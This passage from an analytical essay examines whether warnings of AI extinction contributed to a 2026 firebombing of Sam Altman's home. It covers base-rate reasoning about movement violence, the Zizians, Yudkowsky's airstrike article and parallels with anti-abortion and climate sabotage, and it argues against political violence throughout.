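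Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported a message from December 2025 that read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". It sounds like a threat after the attack, but a moderator who read it beforehand could easily have taken it for a plea to write to Congress.

*From AI doomerism to Molotov cocktail*, a hostile article from Garry's List, says instead that Moreno-Gama "held six community roles within PauseAI" and was not a lone wolf. The two accounts may not conflict. On Discord, a "role" is a label attached to a user's account, and many servers let newcomers choose labels for things like their country or interests. Six such labels would not make somebody an organiser. The article also notes that his username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the holy war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Plenty of peaceful people make that joke, so the name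 is weak evidence.

He left clearer signs elsewhere. In an online exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering a health insurance executive. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI* also describes the attacker's visit to the forum of Stop AI, Sam Kirchner's former group. Stop AI says he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

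Prosecutors in California charged the suspect with eight state offences, including the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard. He pleaded not guilty in May. A judge kept him in custody as a danger to the public but accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain*. The prosecution said he had planned for weeks. His lawyers said he had no criminal record and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and whom they considered a possible co-conspirator, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

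The court heard on July 8 that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of a trial. His public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now, ABC7 San Francisco reported. The judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. He also faced separate federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm.

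### Did the movement's warnings contribute?

The critics make a serious argument, mostly about negligence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, accepts that Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's separate American organisation, never advocates violence. But she complains in Goldman's article that prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, and that this can radicalise young, anxious followers in search of a purpose even if nobody mentions violence.

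The threats attributed to Kirchner five months before the attack had also been a warning to the movement. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* discussed the episode within weeks. Kirchner had said almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". His case supports the critics better than Moreno-Gama's does, because Kirchner had helped found an activist group, whereas Moreno-Gama had only posted in public forums.

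The argument is that speakers should take more care when they know that some of their listeners are fragile and have already seen one apparently break. They could describe the same danger without giving a countdown or calling engineers murderers. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* similarly argues that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise might not. Both arguments can hold even if the warnings are true.

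Some critics weaken the argument by overstating it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* announces a new wave of political violence and opens by describing two attempts to target Altman in one weekend. The second incident was a gunshot near his property that Sunday, for which police arrested two people. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the shooting had targeted Altman.

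The defenders reply that the critics would not accept this standard elsewhere. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate who had joined others in denouncing the attack, calls it a "ridiculous double standard" to blame those who raise awareness of a risk for other people's violence. AI company executives also described the dangers to Congress and all but begged for regulation, according to Gizmodo's *The AI doomers who are playing with fire*. In 2023 Altman signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If warning of extinction makes a person responsible for the attack, then Altman shares responsibility for an attack on his own home. A critic can fairly answer that one sober sentence differs from years of countdowns, but this concedes that the claim itself is acceptable and only the tone is at fault. OpenAI's own staff disagreed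 publicly about how far to blame AI critics' language.

PauseAI also argues that a peaceful movement prevents violence, because without one frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. The evidence from this case is mixed. Moderators at PauseAI and Stop AI discouraged Moreno-Gama, but by PauseAI's account he never joined a protest or a letter-writing campaign in the two years he had to do so. Stop AI's firm answer led him to stop posting on its forum, but he evidently remained interested in violence.

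His mental illness doesn't settle the matter either. A person in acute psychosis can build a delusion from whatever frightening material is around, and in 2026 a lot of it was about AI. On that view, the movement supplied only the theme, and in another decade his delusion would have been about something else. But Weiss-Blatt worries specifically about vulnerable listeners, so a diagnosis is compatible with her argument.

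The published evidence does not support a charge of incitement, because no message made public so far shows anyone at PauseAI or Stop AI encouraging the attacker. The charge that the movement's rhetoric raised the risk of violence is still open, and is best assessed with numbers.

### How many attacks should a peaceful movement expect?

Suppose that one sympathiser in a million turns violent each year. This rate is invented, but political violence is rare enough that a figure of roughly this size is a reasonable starting point. Each sympathiser then has a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of staying peaceful that year. If they all act independently, the chance that all *N* sympathisers stay peaceful is that fraction raised to the power *N*. For any yearly rate *p*, the chance of at least one attack is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

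| Sympathisers | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 2 million | 2 | 86% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.9% |

A movement that grows from 100,000 sympathisers to a million goes from probably having no attack in a given year to probably having one, even if its members are no more violent than before and its message hasn't changed. Outsiders notice the first firebombing but not the growth, and conclude that the movement has turned dangerous. Fear of AI spread from a small circle of specialists to a large part of the public within a few years, so an attack might have happened even if the ideas had no tendency to make people violent.

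An attack can dominate the news for a week and still be only weak evidence that a movement's ideas cause violence. Suppose a movement has a million members, and an observer thinks it equally likely that its ideas have no effect on violence, leaving the rate at one attack per million people a year, or that they double the rate. The chance of at least one attack in a year is 63% in the first case and 86% in the second. Learning that there has been an attack should therefore raise the observer's confidence that the ideas double the rate from 50% to about 58%.

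The same news about a smaller movement would be more informative. With only 100,000 sympathisers, the observer should move from 50% to about 66%, because an attack would have been much less likely if the ideas were harmless. With ten million, at least one attack is nearly certain under either theory, so learning that one has happened should barely change the observer's estimate, and only the number of attacks would help.

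The expected number of attacks depends on whom we count. Many millions of people worry about AI, but far fewer have ever opened PauseAI's Discord server. Suppose the server had 10,000 users. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of committing an attack in a given year, the chance of an attack by any of them that year would be only 1%, so an attack would look damning. Defenders of the movement will want to count everyone who is worried, and critics will want to count only the server's users. But choosing the server because the suspect was found there biases the test. A man who is frightened of AI and thinking about violence will probably seek out others who share his fear. Moreno-Gama visited at least two groups' forums and contacted a podcast, and any of them could afterwards have looked like the cause.

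To show that a movement's ideas raise the rate of violence, researchers would have to compare people who have absorbed them with people of similar age, sex and mental health who have not. They would also have to count attacks of every kind in both groups, or they could mistake a change of target for an increase in violence. If a young man who would have attacked a politician attacks an AI executive instead, the ideas have changed his target without adding to the number of attacks.

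A narrower comparison, among opponents of AI, would help show whether people who think AI will kill everyone are more violent than people who fear for their jobs or don't want a data centre nearby. Some hostility to AI has no obvious connection to extinction. The gunman who fired into an Indianapolis councilman's house left a note about data centres. In one of the more ominous posts that Duffy quotes, a user of an anti-AI forum on Reddit predicted more such attacks because AI was turning human life into a commodity.

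To reliably detect a doubling from one attack per million people per year to two, by the usual statistical standards, either study would need about 23 million person-years of data for each group. With a million people in each group, that would take 23 years, with about 23 attacks in one group and 46 in the other. Nobody is likely to have such figures soon, so confident statements that AI safety rhetoric does or doesn't cause violence are guesses. Evidence about individuals may come sooner. A trial could reveal when Moreno-Gama first thought of violence and what he had been reading. That might show influence in his case, but not how often such rhetoric leads to violence.

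### The Unabomber as an argument

In May 2012, the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, paid for a digital billboard on an expressway near Chicago showing Ted Kaczynski and the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" It planned more billboards with Charles Manson and Fidel Castro. In its press release, Heartland called the most prominent believers in global warming "murderers, tyrants, and madmen", though it said that not all believers were.

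Heartland's use of Kaczynski to discredit belief in global warming was almost purely guilt by association. About two-thirds of Americans believed at the time that the world was warming, so many murderers must have believed it, as must many peaceful people. Heartland did not compare rates of violence among believers and doubters. The belief had not driven Kaczynski to kill either, since his manifesto mentions the greenhouse effect only in passing.

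The billboard hurt Heartland more than it hurt climate science. The institute took it down after about a day, but several corporate donors withdrew, and staff who worked on insurance left to start their own think tank. This is only one case, though. The message was unusually crude and the donors had reputations to protect, so a subtler version might have worked better.

Bill Joy's use of Kaczynski is harder to judge, because Joy drew the connection himself. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in *Wired*, he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could threaten humanity's survival. He quoted a long passage about people becoming so dependent on intelligent machines that they can no longer switch them off. He had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and didn't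 discover that Kaczynski had written it until he turned the page.

Joy had strong reasons to reject Kaczynski's argument about dependence on machines. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and criminally insane but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning of that one passage. This seems right, since an argument is good or bad whoever makes it, and Joy told his readers that this one was Kaczynski's.

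A decent objection to quoting Kaczynski at all is that he killed partly to get an audience. In 1995 *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto after he offered to stop killing if a newspaper published it, and every respectful citation arguably rewards him a little more. Joy could instead have cited the English novelist Samuel Butler, who expressed a similar worry in 1863 when he wrote that machines were gaining ground on their makers. But the objection only concerns whom to cite and doesn't affect whether the worry is sound.

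Kaczynski's programme called for the destruction of the industrial system, and he used that aim to justify his bombs. People who adopt the programme or praise the bombing cannot complain of guilt by association, because they have endorsed the violence itself. Someone who only agrees with his observations about machines, such as a paragraph on dependence on technology, has not endorsed the violence.

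### The Zizians

The group that journalists call the Zizians is the most difficult case for AI safety advocates. Its members gathered around a blogger known as Ziz, and several came from the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, a social and intellectual scene devoted to clear reasoning, where many people worry about AI. Authorities have connected people associated with the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead were a landlord in California, one associate's parents in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and two associates of the group who died in violent confrontations.

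Some of these people had attended the community's workshops and argued on its websites, and Ziz had moved to the area out of concern about AI. The group seems to have combined that concern with radical veganism, an unusual theory of the mind, and a conviction that one should never give in to threats. Believing that the stakes are enormous can make ordinary rules seem trivial, so the community's ideas may well have played some part in what happened.

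The victims of the killings linked to the Zizians had no role in AI. Prosecutors have alleged a feud with a landlord, a killing within a family and a shootout at a traffic stop, none of which would slow the development of AI. The group had also broken bitterly with the organisations it came from. In 2019, police arrested four people, including Ziz, at a protest against a rationalist event, and members of the rationalist community had published warnings about the group before the killings of 2025. Commentators have described the Zizians as a vegan cult, a transgender cult and an AI doomsday cult, and their choice of label often seems to depend on which group they already disliked.

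The base-rate defence is much weaker here than in Moreno-Gama's case because the rationalist community is small and does not have millions of peaceful sympathisers to set against the killings. But the formula also assumes that people turn violent independently, and the Zizians lived together, cut themselves off and influenced one another. It is therefore more accurate to treat the six deaths as the result of one event, the formation of a violent group, than as six separate signs of what rationalist ideas do to people, and to ask how often small, intense communities produce such a group. Isolation under a dominant leader may have made this one dangerous, as it has led to killings in groups with very different beliefs.

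### Why people blame the whole group

People are inconsistent about when they blame a group for the actions of one member. Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims for Individual Acts of Violence*, studied how far Americans blamed Muslims in general for terrorist attacks by Muslim extremists. Those who assigned more blame were also more hostile to Muslims in their attitudes and behaviour. The researchers then compared different messages intended to reduce the blame, and most of them failed.

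The message that worked pointed out a double standard. Americans who blamed Muslims for an attack by a Muslim did not usually blame white people or Christians for attacks by members of those groups. In an exercise based on this, participants first considered how responsible groups such as white people or Christians were for violence by individual members, then answered a similar question about Muslims. After rejecting blame for their own group, many people blamed Muslims less and became less hostile towards them. In a later study in Spain, Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola found that the effect was still present a year later.

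The exercise is easy to adapt to a political movement, though it may not work as well there. Someone who blames PauseAI for Moreno-Gama could ask how much blame an ordinary opponent of abortion bears for the murder of an abortion doctor, or how much a neighbour who signed a petition against a data centre bears for the shots in Indianapolis. They might honestly answer "some", but they should then give the same answer in all three cases.

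Most people are born into their race and many into their religion, but activists choose their movement and can leave it or change its rules. So it is more reasonable to ask a movement what it did to discourage violence than to ask this of a billion Muslims. Onlookers seem to reason this way. After two students murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, Lickel, Schmader and Hamilton asked people how responsible the killers' parents and friends were. People blamed a group more if it seemed tightly knit, partly because they assumed that its members could have known and intervened.

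The word used for the attacker's relationship to the movement therefore matters a great deal. Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", which suggests meetings, colleagues and someone who should have noticed the danger. "A man who posted 34 messages on a public server" suggests much less involvement. Three days after the attack, Fortune published Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) under a headline that ended with the words "a 20-year-old AI doomer". That label is accurate about his alleged beliefs, but it also groups him with everyone else who holds them. Elmore told Goldman that people would find it harder to generalize about the whole movement as they learned more about AI. She may well be right, since people tend to see fewer differences among members of a group they don't know well.

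## The argument that sincere believers would turn to violence

Almost everyone who fears extinction by AI is peaceful, and some commentators think this needs explaining. Around the time of the attack on Altman's home, people online told AI safety advocates that they should either support such attacks or admit that they did not believe their own warnings. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. These people believe that AI will kill everyone.
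2. Anyone who believes that should do whatever makes it less likely.
3. Violence against AI companies would make it less likely.
4. So these people should be violent.

Few people who make the argument want anyone to act on its conclusion. Some use it to accuse advocates of insincerity, reasoning that they would be violent if they meant what they said. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several such posts in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One called the advocates cowards who "believe in nothing", and another asked Holly Elmore why she didn't "go bomb a data center". Others use it to call for silence, on the grounds that a belief that leads to violence is too dangerous to spread. After the attack, one commentator wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity "are contributing to this" and had to stop.

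The security scholar Russell Lundberg gives a more careful account of the danger in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*. He argues that people who have lost a job or dislike a nearby data centre want something specific, which naturally limits their anger, while people who think a technology will end the species have no such limit. He adds that violence over this belief is uncommon because few people hold it intensely enough to kill for it. But a person can be completely convinced that AI will kill everyone and still think that murder is wrong or useless, so intensity may not be what separates the violent from the peaceful.

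It is odd to accuse advocates of not believing their warnings and also call for their silence for fear of what that belief will make them do. A critic could answer that the leaders are frauds and only their followers are sincere, but that would need evidence about particular leaders. Mowshowitz, who has serious disagreements with PauseAI, says he knows of nobody who claims to fear catastrophe without feeling that fear.

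Peacefulness is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an advocate is sincere, and that 1% of sincere believers would turn violent but no insincere ones would. Learning that the advocate is peaceful should lower the observer's estimate to 49.7%. If 90% of sincere believers would turn violent, it should fall to 9%. The accusation of insincerity is therefore convincing only to someone who already thinks that most sincere believers would turn violent, which is the point in dispute.

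The argument also concludes only that believers ought to be violent, which doesn't mean they would be. People often fail to do what they think they ought to do, especially when it could put them in prison for life. Many smokers, for example, keep smoking even though they sincerely believe it will kill them.

The first premise is too simple, since many people in the movement think extinction is a serious possibility rather than a certainty. But correcting it doesn't help the defence much, because someone who accepted the other premises could reach the same conclusion from even a 10% chance that everyone will die. The premises about morality and effectiveness matter more.

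### Moral limits on preventing a catastrophe

The second premise assumes that a good enough end justifies any means. This fits consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, but not deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes. A deontologist can accept every claim about extinction and still refuse to kill anyone to prevent it, just as most people would refuse to kill a healthy patient to save five others who needed organs.

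It is less clear whether such limits survive when everyone's life is at stake. In *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?*, Battistoni (2022) writes, "Faced with extinction, nearly everyone turns out to be a consequentialist." Many deontologists accept that a large enough disaster can override a moral rule. A defence of nonviolence that depends on rejecting consequentialism will therefore fail to persuade some of the people who most need persuading.

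In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky suggested that evolution has shaped people to believe they are seizing power for everyone's good when they are really serving themselves. He compared this to running on "corrupted hardware". A would-be revolutionary feels righteous either way, so the feeling is little evidence that his plan will help. Yudkowsky proposed that consequentialists who know they have this bias should adopt a rule, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe", against the acts it tends to lead them towards.

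The reason for the second half of that rule is that people can't be sure which murders would benefit the tribe. Forbidding one that really would makes the tribe worse off, but if most murders that seem beneficial are not, a tribe that never makes exceptions will do better than one that trusts each member to spot the exceptions that would help.

Philosophers often test such rules by imagining someone who knows for certain that a runaway train will kill five people unless they push one person in front of it. Yudkowsky considered replying that a human can never be that certain, but he admitted that this felt like a dodge. He also conceded that his rule is still consequentialist. He did not think killing one person to save five was inherently wrong, and he would not have applied the rule to an AI with reliable judgement.

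His evolutionary explanation fits a politician plotting a coup better than it fits a man with a firebomb, who can expect prison rather than power. But the rule does not depend on that explanation. A frightened, isolated person can badly misjudge the effects of an attack without wanting to rule anyone, and may enjoy feeling like humanity's saviour.

Self-defence is a harder problem for the moral reply. Most people think it is permissible to use force against someone who is about to kill innocent people, and an AI executive may look like such a person to someone who expects extinction. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued that sane people cannot be expected to refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. But the law generally allows defensive force only when an attack is imminent and force is necessary to stop it. Killing an executive would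 not stop the threat in the way that shooting a gunman does, because the company's computers would keep running. The case for self-defence therefore depends on the third premise.

### Would violence make extinction less likely?

Yudkowsky's main argument against that premise, written after the attack on Altman's home, is that the people and companies building AI are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the lab down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would find jobs elsewhere. Individual scientists are replaceable too, because somebody else would make the next discovery a few months later.

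On this view, ruining a whole company wouldn't help either, because the supply of specialised chips limits AI development. Nvidia, the leading designer, can sell every chip it produces, so if one customer disappeared, that customer's rivals would buy the chips. A superhuman AI built in Iceland could kill people in California, so a ban would have to apply everywhere, and only governments acting together could impose one.

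In many causes, partial success does some good. Stopping one coal-fired power station prevents a little warming, even if hundreds of others keep running. Yudkowsky thinks AI is different, because shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

He compares an attacker to the parent of a child with terminal cancer who starts killing puppies. Whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis makes no difference, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A commenter objected that no would-be attacker would recognise himself in this, since puppies have nothing to do with cancer and Altman has a lot to do with AI. The commenter proposed a parent who kills cigarette smokers instead. That is a better comparison, because smoking causes cancer but killing smokers still wouldn't cure the child.

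The replaceability argument has two weak points. First, Yudkowsky accepts that losing some research would buy a little time, and a person who thinks the world is close to agreeing a treaty might value a few months highly. Second, fear could affect a replacement as much as the person replaced. Another commenter suggested that the attacker may have hoped to make the whole profession less attractive, since executives want money and prestige but don't want to die violently.

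The premise still fails despite these two points. Deterrence would have to work on every serious developer in every country, including any that a government protects, and companies this rich can buy a lot of security. An attack would also use up the public goodwill that a treaty needs, since research on radical flanks suggests that extreme tactics damage the groups that use them and may damage their cause. Gaining a few months would probably not be worth that loss.

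Yudkowsky also points out that some supporters of faster AI development have taunted safety advocates for being peaceful. He reasons that they would be too afraid to do this if they thought violence would slow AI down. This is weaker evidence than he thinks, because most people who post a taunt probably want to embarrass an opponent and don't expect anybody to act on it.

### "You only said that it wouldn't work"

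An advocate who rejects violence because it is ineffective seems to leave it open for cases where it would work. One poster Mowshowitz quotes told Yudkowsky that his only logical reason for restraint was that violence would be ineffective, and that his views therefore "justify violence of any kind".

Mowshowitz calls this perhaps the worst argument of all. He says nearly everyone already agrees that murder is wrong, so advocates spend their time on the less obvious point that violence wouldn't work. Someone who tells a friend that robbing a bank won't solve his money troubles isn't endorsing robberies that would. Mowshowitz also says that political violence would be immoral even if it worked. Yudkowsky stressed ineffectiveness for a different reason. He thought some readers would not believe assurances that safety advocates are moral people, but that anyone could follow the argument that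 an attack would not save the world.

The objection is partly true. Yudkowsky is not an absolute pacifist, and in 2023 he wrote that one could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt. But very few people are absolute pacifists. Most people admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler, and nobody concludes that these admirers are a danger to their own government. Being willing to accept violence in some conceivable case is too common to set AI safety advocates apart.

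The main difficulty with arguing that violence is ineffective is that listeners can check the calculation for themselves, and among many thousands of frightened people, somebody will get a different answer. He may decide that one particular researcher is irreplaceable, or that a month's delay justifies killing someone. A flat moral rule against violence gives him no calculation to redo, and the 2008 essay explains why even a consequentialist should want such a rule. But the rule may not restrain a person who thinks that extinction overrides every rule, and the argument from ineffectiveness might, so a movement has good reason to use both.

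### Can a belief be too dangerous to be true?

Some people conclude that a belief must be wrong because it might inspire violence. This is a fallacy called an appeal to consequences. Yudkowsky mocks it by imagining laws of physics that prevent a fact from being true if it could be used to justify violence. In 1945, many people thought that if every country acquired nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them. That fear could have led a desperate person to attack the owners of a uranium mine, but this possibility had no bearing on whether the fear was correct.

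A more sensible kind of caution can resemble this argument. Prophets have announced the end of the world many times, and some of their followers have done terrible things. A listener who cannot judge the technical arguments about AI may reasonably demand better evidence for a claim that seems to call for drastic action than for one that doesn't. This is a reason to examine the claim more closely, and people who have already done so should rely on what they found.

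The risk of violence can still be a reason to express a true belief with care. Mowshowitz dismisses the demand for silence but accepts much of this milder request. He would keep statements of cause and effect, such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", and drop moral condemnation, which gives violent people a target without adding information about the danger.

If the warning of extinction is correct, suppressing it could prevent governments from acting in time. Even if it is wrong, open debate is the best way to find out. That debate could also increase the number of attacks by an unknown amount. People who want less discussion of extinction should at least estimate both risks, but those Mowshowitz quotes mostly don't address whether the warning might be true.

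### The airstrike on a rogue data centre

Critics who say that AI safety advocates secretly favour violence often cite an article that Yudkowsky published in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In the article, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce advanced AI, with governments tracking the sale of every relevant chip. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

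The article came up at a White House press briefing and spread widely in distorted form. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop. He had not written that, and within two days he explained that he meant a conventional strike, which governments should be willing to carry out even if the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He also said he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. Other people attributed the phrases "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters" to him, but he had used neither.

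Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the confusion. The article did ask governments to make preventing extinction by AI a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, so Vice's headline is a fair if crude summary, although the sentence about threats is not. "Bombing datacenters" is also misleading, though more subtly, because it leaves out who does the bombing and when. An airstrike is a bombing, but a reader could easily imagine a man with a truck bomb.

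Yudkowsky's defence depends on distinguishing state enforcement from private attacks. He accepts that every law rests on force, since a person who refuses to pay taxes, ignores the fines and then tries to escape from jail may end up shot. But people can learn what the law requires and stay safe by obeying it, whereas they can't learn the demands of every frightened stranger. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that Altman should have to fear only the force of his country, state, county and city, under a law that forbids everyone from building superintelligence.

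Governments also offer some protection against one person's mistakes. A commenter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a forum discussion of the 2023 article, argued that people who know they are far more pessimistic than most experts should be wary of taking extreme action on their own. The commenter was less worried about them recommending such action to a government, which would also hear from experts with more typical views. This is much the same concern as in the 2008 essay: if human judgement is unreliable, decisions about force should go through many people who can reject them.

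The distinction has limits. A commenter on the 2026 essay pointed out that states can be lawless and capricious, and that in the English Civil War Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules the king was breaking. Yudkowsky says he is describing a state that works well, and that many real states don't.

The critics' best reply is that Yudkowsky was proposing attacks on any country that built a forbidden system, whether or not it had joined the treaty. One critic in the forum discussion wrote, "That is not a treaty enforcement mechanism." Citizens are subject to the laws of the country they live in, but a state is generally not bound by a treaty it has rejected, so bombing it would look more like war than policing. Vice added that a strike by the United States or China on the other's data centres would certainly start a war.

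Defenders in the same discussion compared the proposal to the ban on biological weapons, arguing that a country that openly built such weapons might also face military action. They also pointed to Israel's airstrikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a wider war. Another participant noted that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so they were weak evidence about a strike on Russia or China. Yudkowsky also cited the raid on Iraq, but conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that his proposal was "extraordinary". The raid is an awkward precedent for lawful force because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter.

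The proposal could still be right if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes. One opponent in the discussion thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. The dispute is about how large the risk is and whether threatening force would make war more or less likely. Yudkowsky thinks a clear warning would make war less likely, because countries often blunder into wars after misjudging what their rivals will fight over.

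The critics are right that "enforcing a treaty" is too mild a description of bombing a country that never signed it, but they have not shown that the article supports private violence. People often call for military action, and listeners don't usually infer that they should attack somebody themselves. Supporting missile shipments to Ukraine, for example, does not oblige a person to firebomb the Russian embassy.

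### The same challenge to other movements

Opponents of abortion have faced this argument for decades. Critics ask why people who really think that abortion kills children don't stop it by force, as they would stop someone from killing toddlers. The third premise is more plausible for abortion than for AI, because preventing some abortions counts as a success even if others continue. Yudkowsky himself uses the example of a state ban that prevents 1,000 abortions a year. An opponent of abortion who thinks like this cannot say that only a worldwide ban would help.

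A few people have accepted the conclusion. Paul Hill, a former minister, shot dead an abortion doctor and the doctor's escort in Florida in 1994 and called the killings defensive. The great majority of abortion opponents reject such acts, often because they object to abortion as a form of killing. That objection does not fully explain their restraint, since many of them would accept lethal force to protect a toddler. Still, respect for the law, moral doubt and fear of prison are all simpler explanations than millions of people lying about their beliefs.

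In a 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, the novelist John Lanchester found it "strange and striking" that climate activists had committed no acts of terrorism, since people felt as strongly about the climate as about animal rights and the targets were easy. He calculated that fifty people who each scratched four large cars a night could damage 6,000 in a month and soon rid London's streets of such cars. He wondered whether activists were too nice and too educated for terrorism, and then whether even the most committed could not quite bring themselves to believe in climate change.

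Lanchester suggested that activists only half-believed their warnings, and admitted that he too found the subject hard to think about, as he had once found nuclear war. He did not accuse them of pretending, and half-belief is the more plausible explanation. But he gave no argument for his claim that terrorism was the most effective form of political action open to an individual. If that claim is wrong, the lack of violence is much less puzzling. James Butler suggested in the London Review of Books (2021) that activists also stayed peaceful because few people wanted to discuss the merits of terrorism in the years after the attacks of September 2001.

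Malm (2021), in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, named the puzzle "Lanchester's paradox" and drew a different lesson from it. He thought activists should act on their belief in the danger, which he didn't question, by destroying the machines that cause it. Annual carbon dioxide emissions had risen by about 60% since he joined a protest at the first United Nations climate summit in 1995, and he saw no sign that peaceful pressure was slowing investment in fossil fuels.

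Malm gives a 2018 protest in the Dutch province of Groningen as one example of how deep the restraint went. About 700 activists blockaded a gas facility, and police attacked some of them with batons and pepper spray on a railway line. The activists were standing on thousands of loose stones, but nobody threw one. Malm admits that this discipline was useful because it won sympathy in the Dutch press and, at a similar blockade in Sweden, allowed him to bring his two children. But he asks whether a movement must rule out all other tactics forever.

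He concedes that nobody knows whether a campaign of sabotage would work, because nobody has tried one on the scale he has in mind. Battistoni argues that this is the main gap in his book. It is easy to explain why a catastrophe might justify wrecking a pipeline, she says, and much harder to show that wrecking it would make governments close the fossil fuel industry. She thinks governments would be far more likely to crush the movement.

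Battistoni uses the Weather Underground as a test case. The group grew out of Students for a Democratic Society, an American student movement that had perhaps 100,000 members at its peak. Its founders were preoccupied with the Vietnam War, and they turned to bombing because years of mass protest had not ended it. They claimed about 25 bombings, including one at the Pentagon, while most of the war's opponents remained peaceful. The war lasted another five years. Battistoni finds it hard to say whether the bombings shortened it, but she is confident that they helped divide the left and sent some of the bombers to prison for decades.

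Her explanation of Lanchester's paradox is simple. The American government has enormous surveillance powers and punishes saboteurs severely. Prosecutors sometimes seek longer sentences by treating damage to a pipeline as terrorism. An activist entirely convinced that the climate is collapsing may still leave the pipeline alone because she doesn't want to spend years in prison for sabotage that probably won't work.

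## The extremist label: from "eco-terrorism" to "anti-tech extremism"

Prosecutors who ask a judge to sentence a saboteur as a terrorist are using an idea that an opponent of environmentalism helped to popularise. In 1983 Ron Arnold published "Eco-Terrorism", an article about sabotage against industry, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He later defined the term as "a crime committed to save nature". Arnold went on to lead the "wise use" movement, which defended loggers, miners and ranchers against environmental regulation, and he told reporters that he wanted to destroy the environmental movement. His motives don't settle whether the word fits an arsonist. But his definition doesn't require anybody to be hurt or frightened, so it would also cover a protester who trespasses to stop a bulldozer.

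An extremist label is an official or public category that places a cause among security threats. Without one, police in Colorado might investigate an arson and police in Illinois a raid on a fur farm as unrelated crimes. Once officials put both crimes under one label, they can count them together, report a trend, rank it against other threats and ask for staff and money. The label also draws attention to people who have committed no crime, because investigators looking for the next arsonist will naturally start with those who share the last one's cause.

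### The Earth Liberation Front and the FBI

British activists started the Earth Liberation Front in 1992 as an offshoot of Earth First!, a radical environmental group known for spiking trees. The Front's first large arsons in the United States came in 1996. It had no headquarters or membership list. Anyone could burn a building and claim the fire in its name if they followed a few guidelines, including taking precautions against harming people or animals.

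The arsonists killed nobody, but they destroyed a great deal of property. A 2003 fire at an unfinished apartment complex in San Diego caused about $50 million in damage, roughly four times the damage at the Colorado ski resort. In 2001 a cell burned a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because its members believed a researcher there was genetically engineering poplars. The fire also destroyed rare plants that the centre kept for conservation.

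The definition of eco-terrorism that FBI officials gave Congress in 2002 was narrower than Arnold's. It required criminal violence, or the threat of it, by an environmentally minded group acting for political reasons or to reach a wider audience. It still included violence against property, so the Front clearly qualified.

In 2004 John Lewis, a senior FBI counterterrorism official, told a Senate committee that the Animal Liberation Front, the Earth Liberation Front and related groups had committed more than 1,100 criminal acts since 1976, causing about $110 million in damage. A year later he told another committee that eco-terrorism and animal rights extremism were the country's top domestic terrorism threat.

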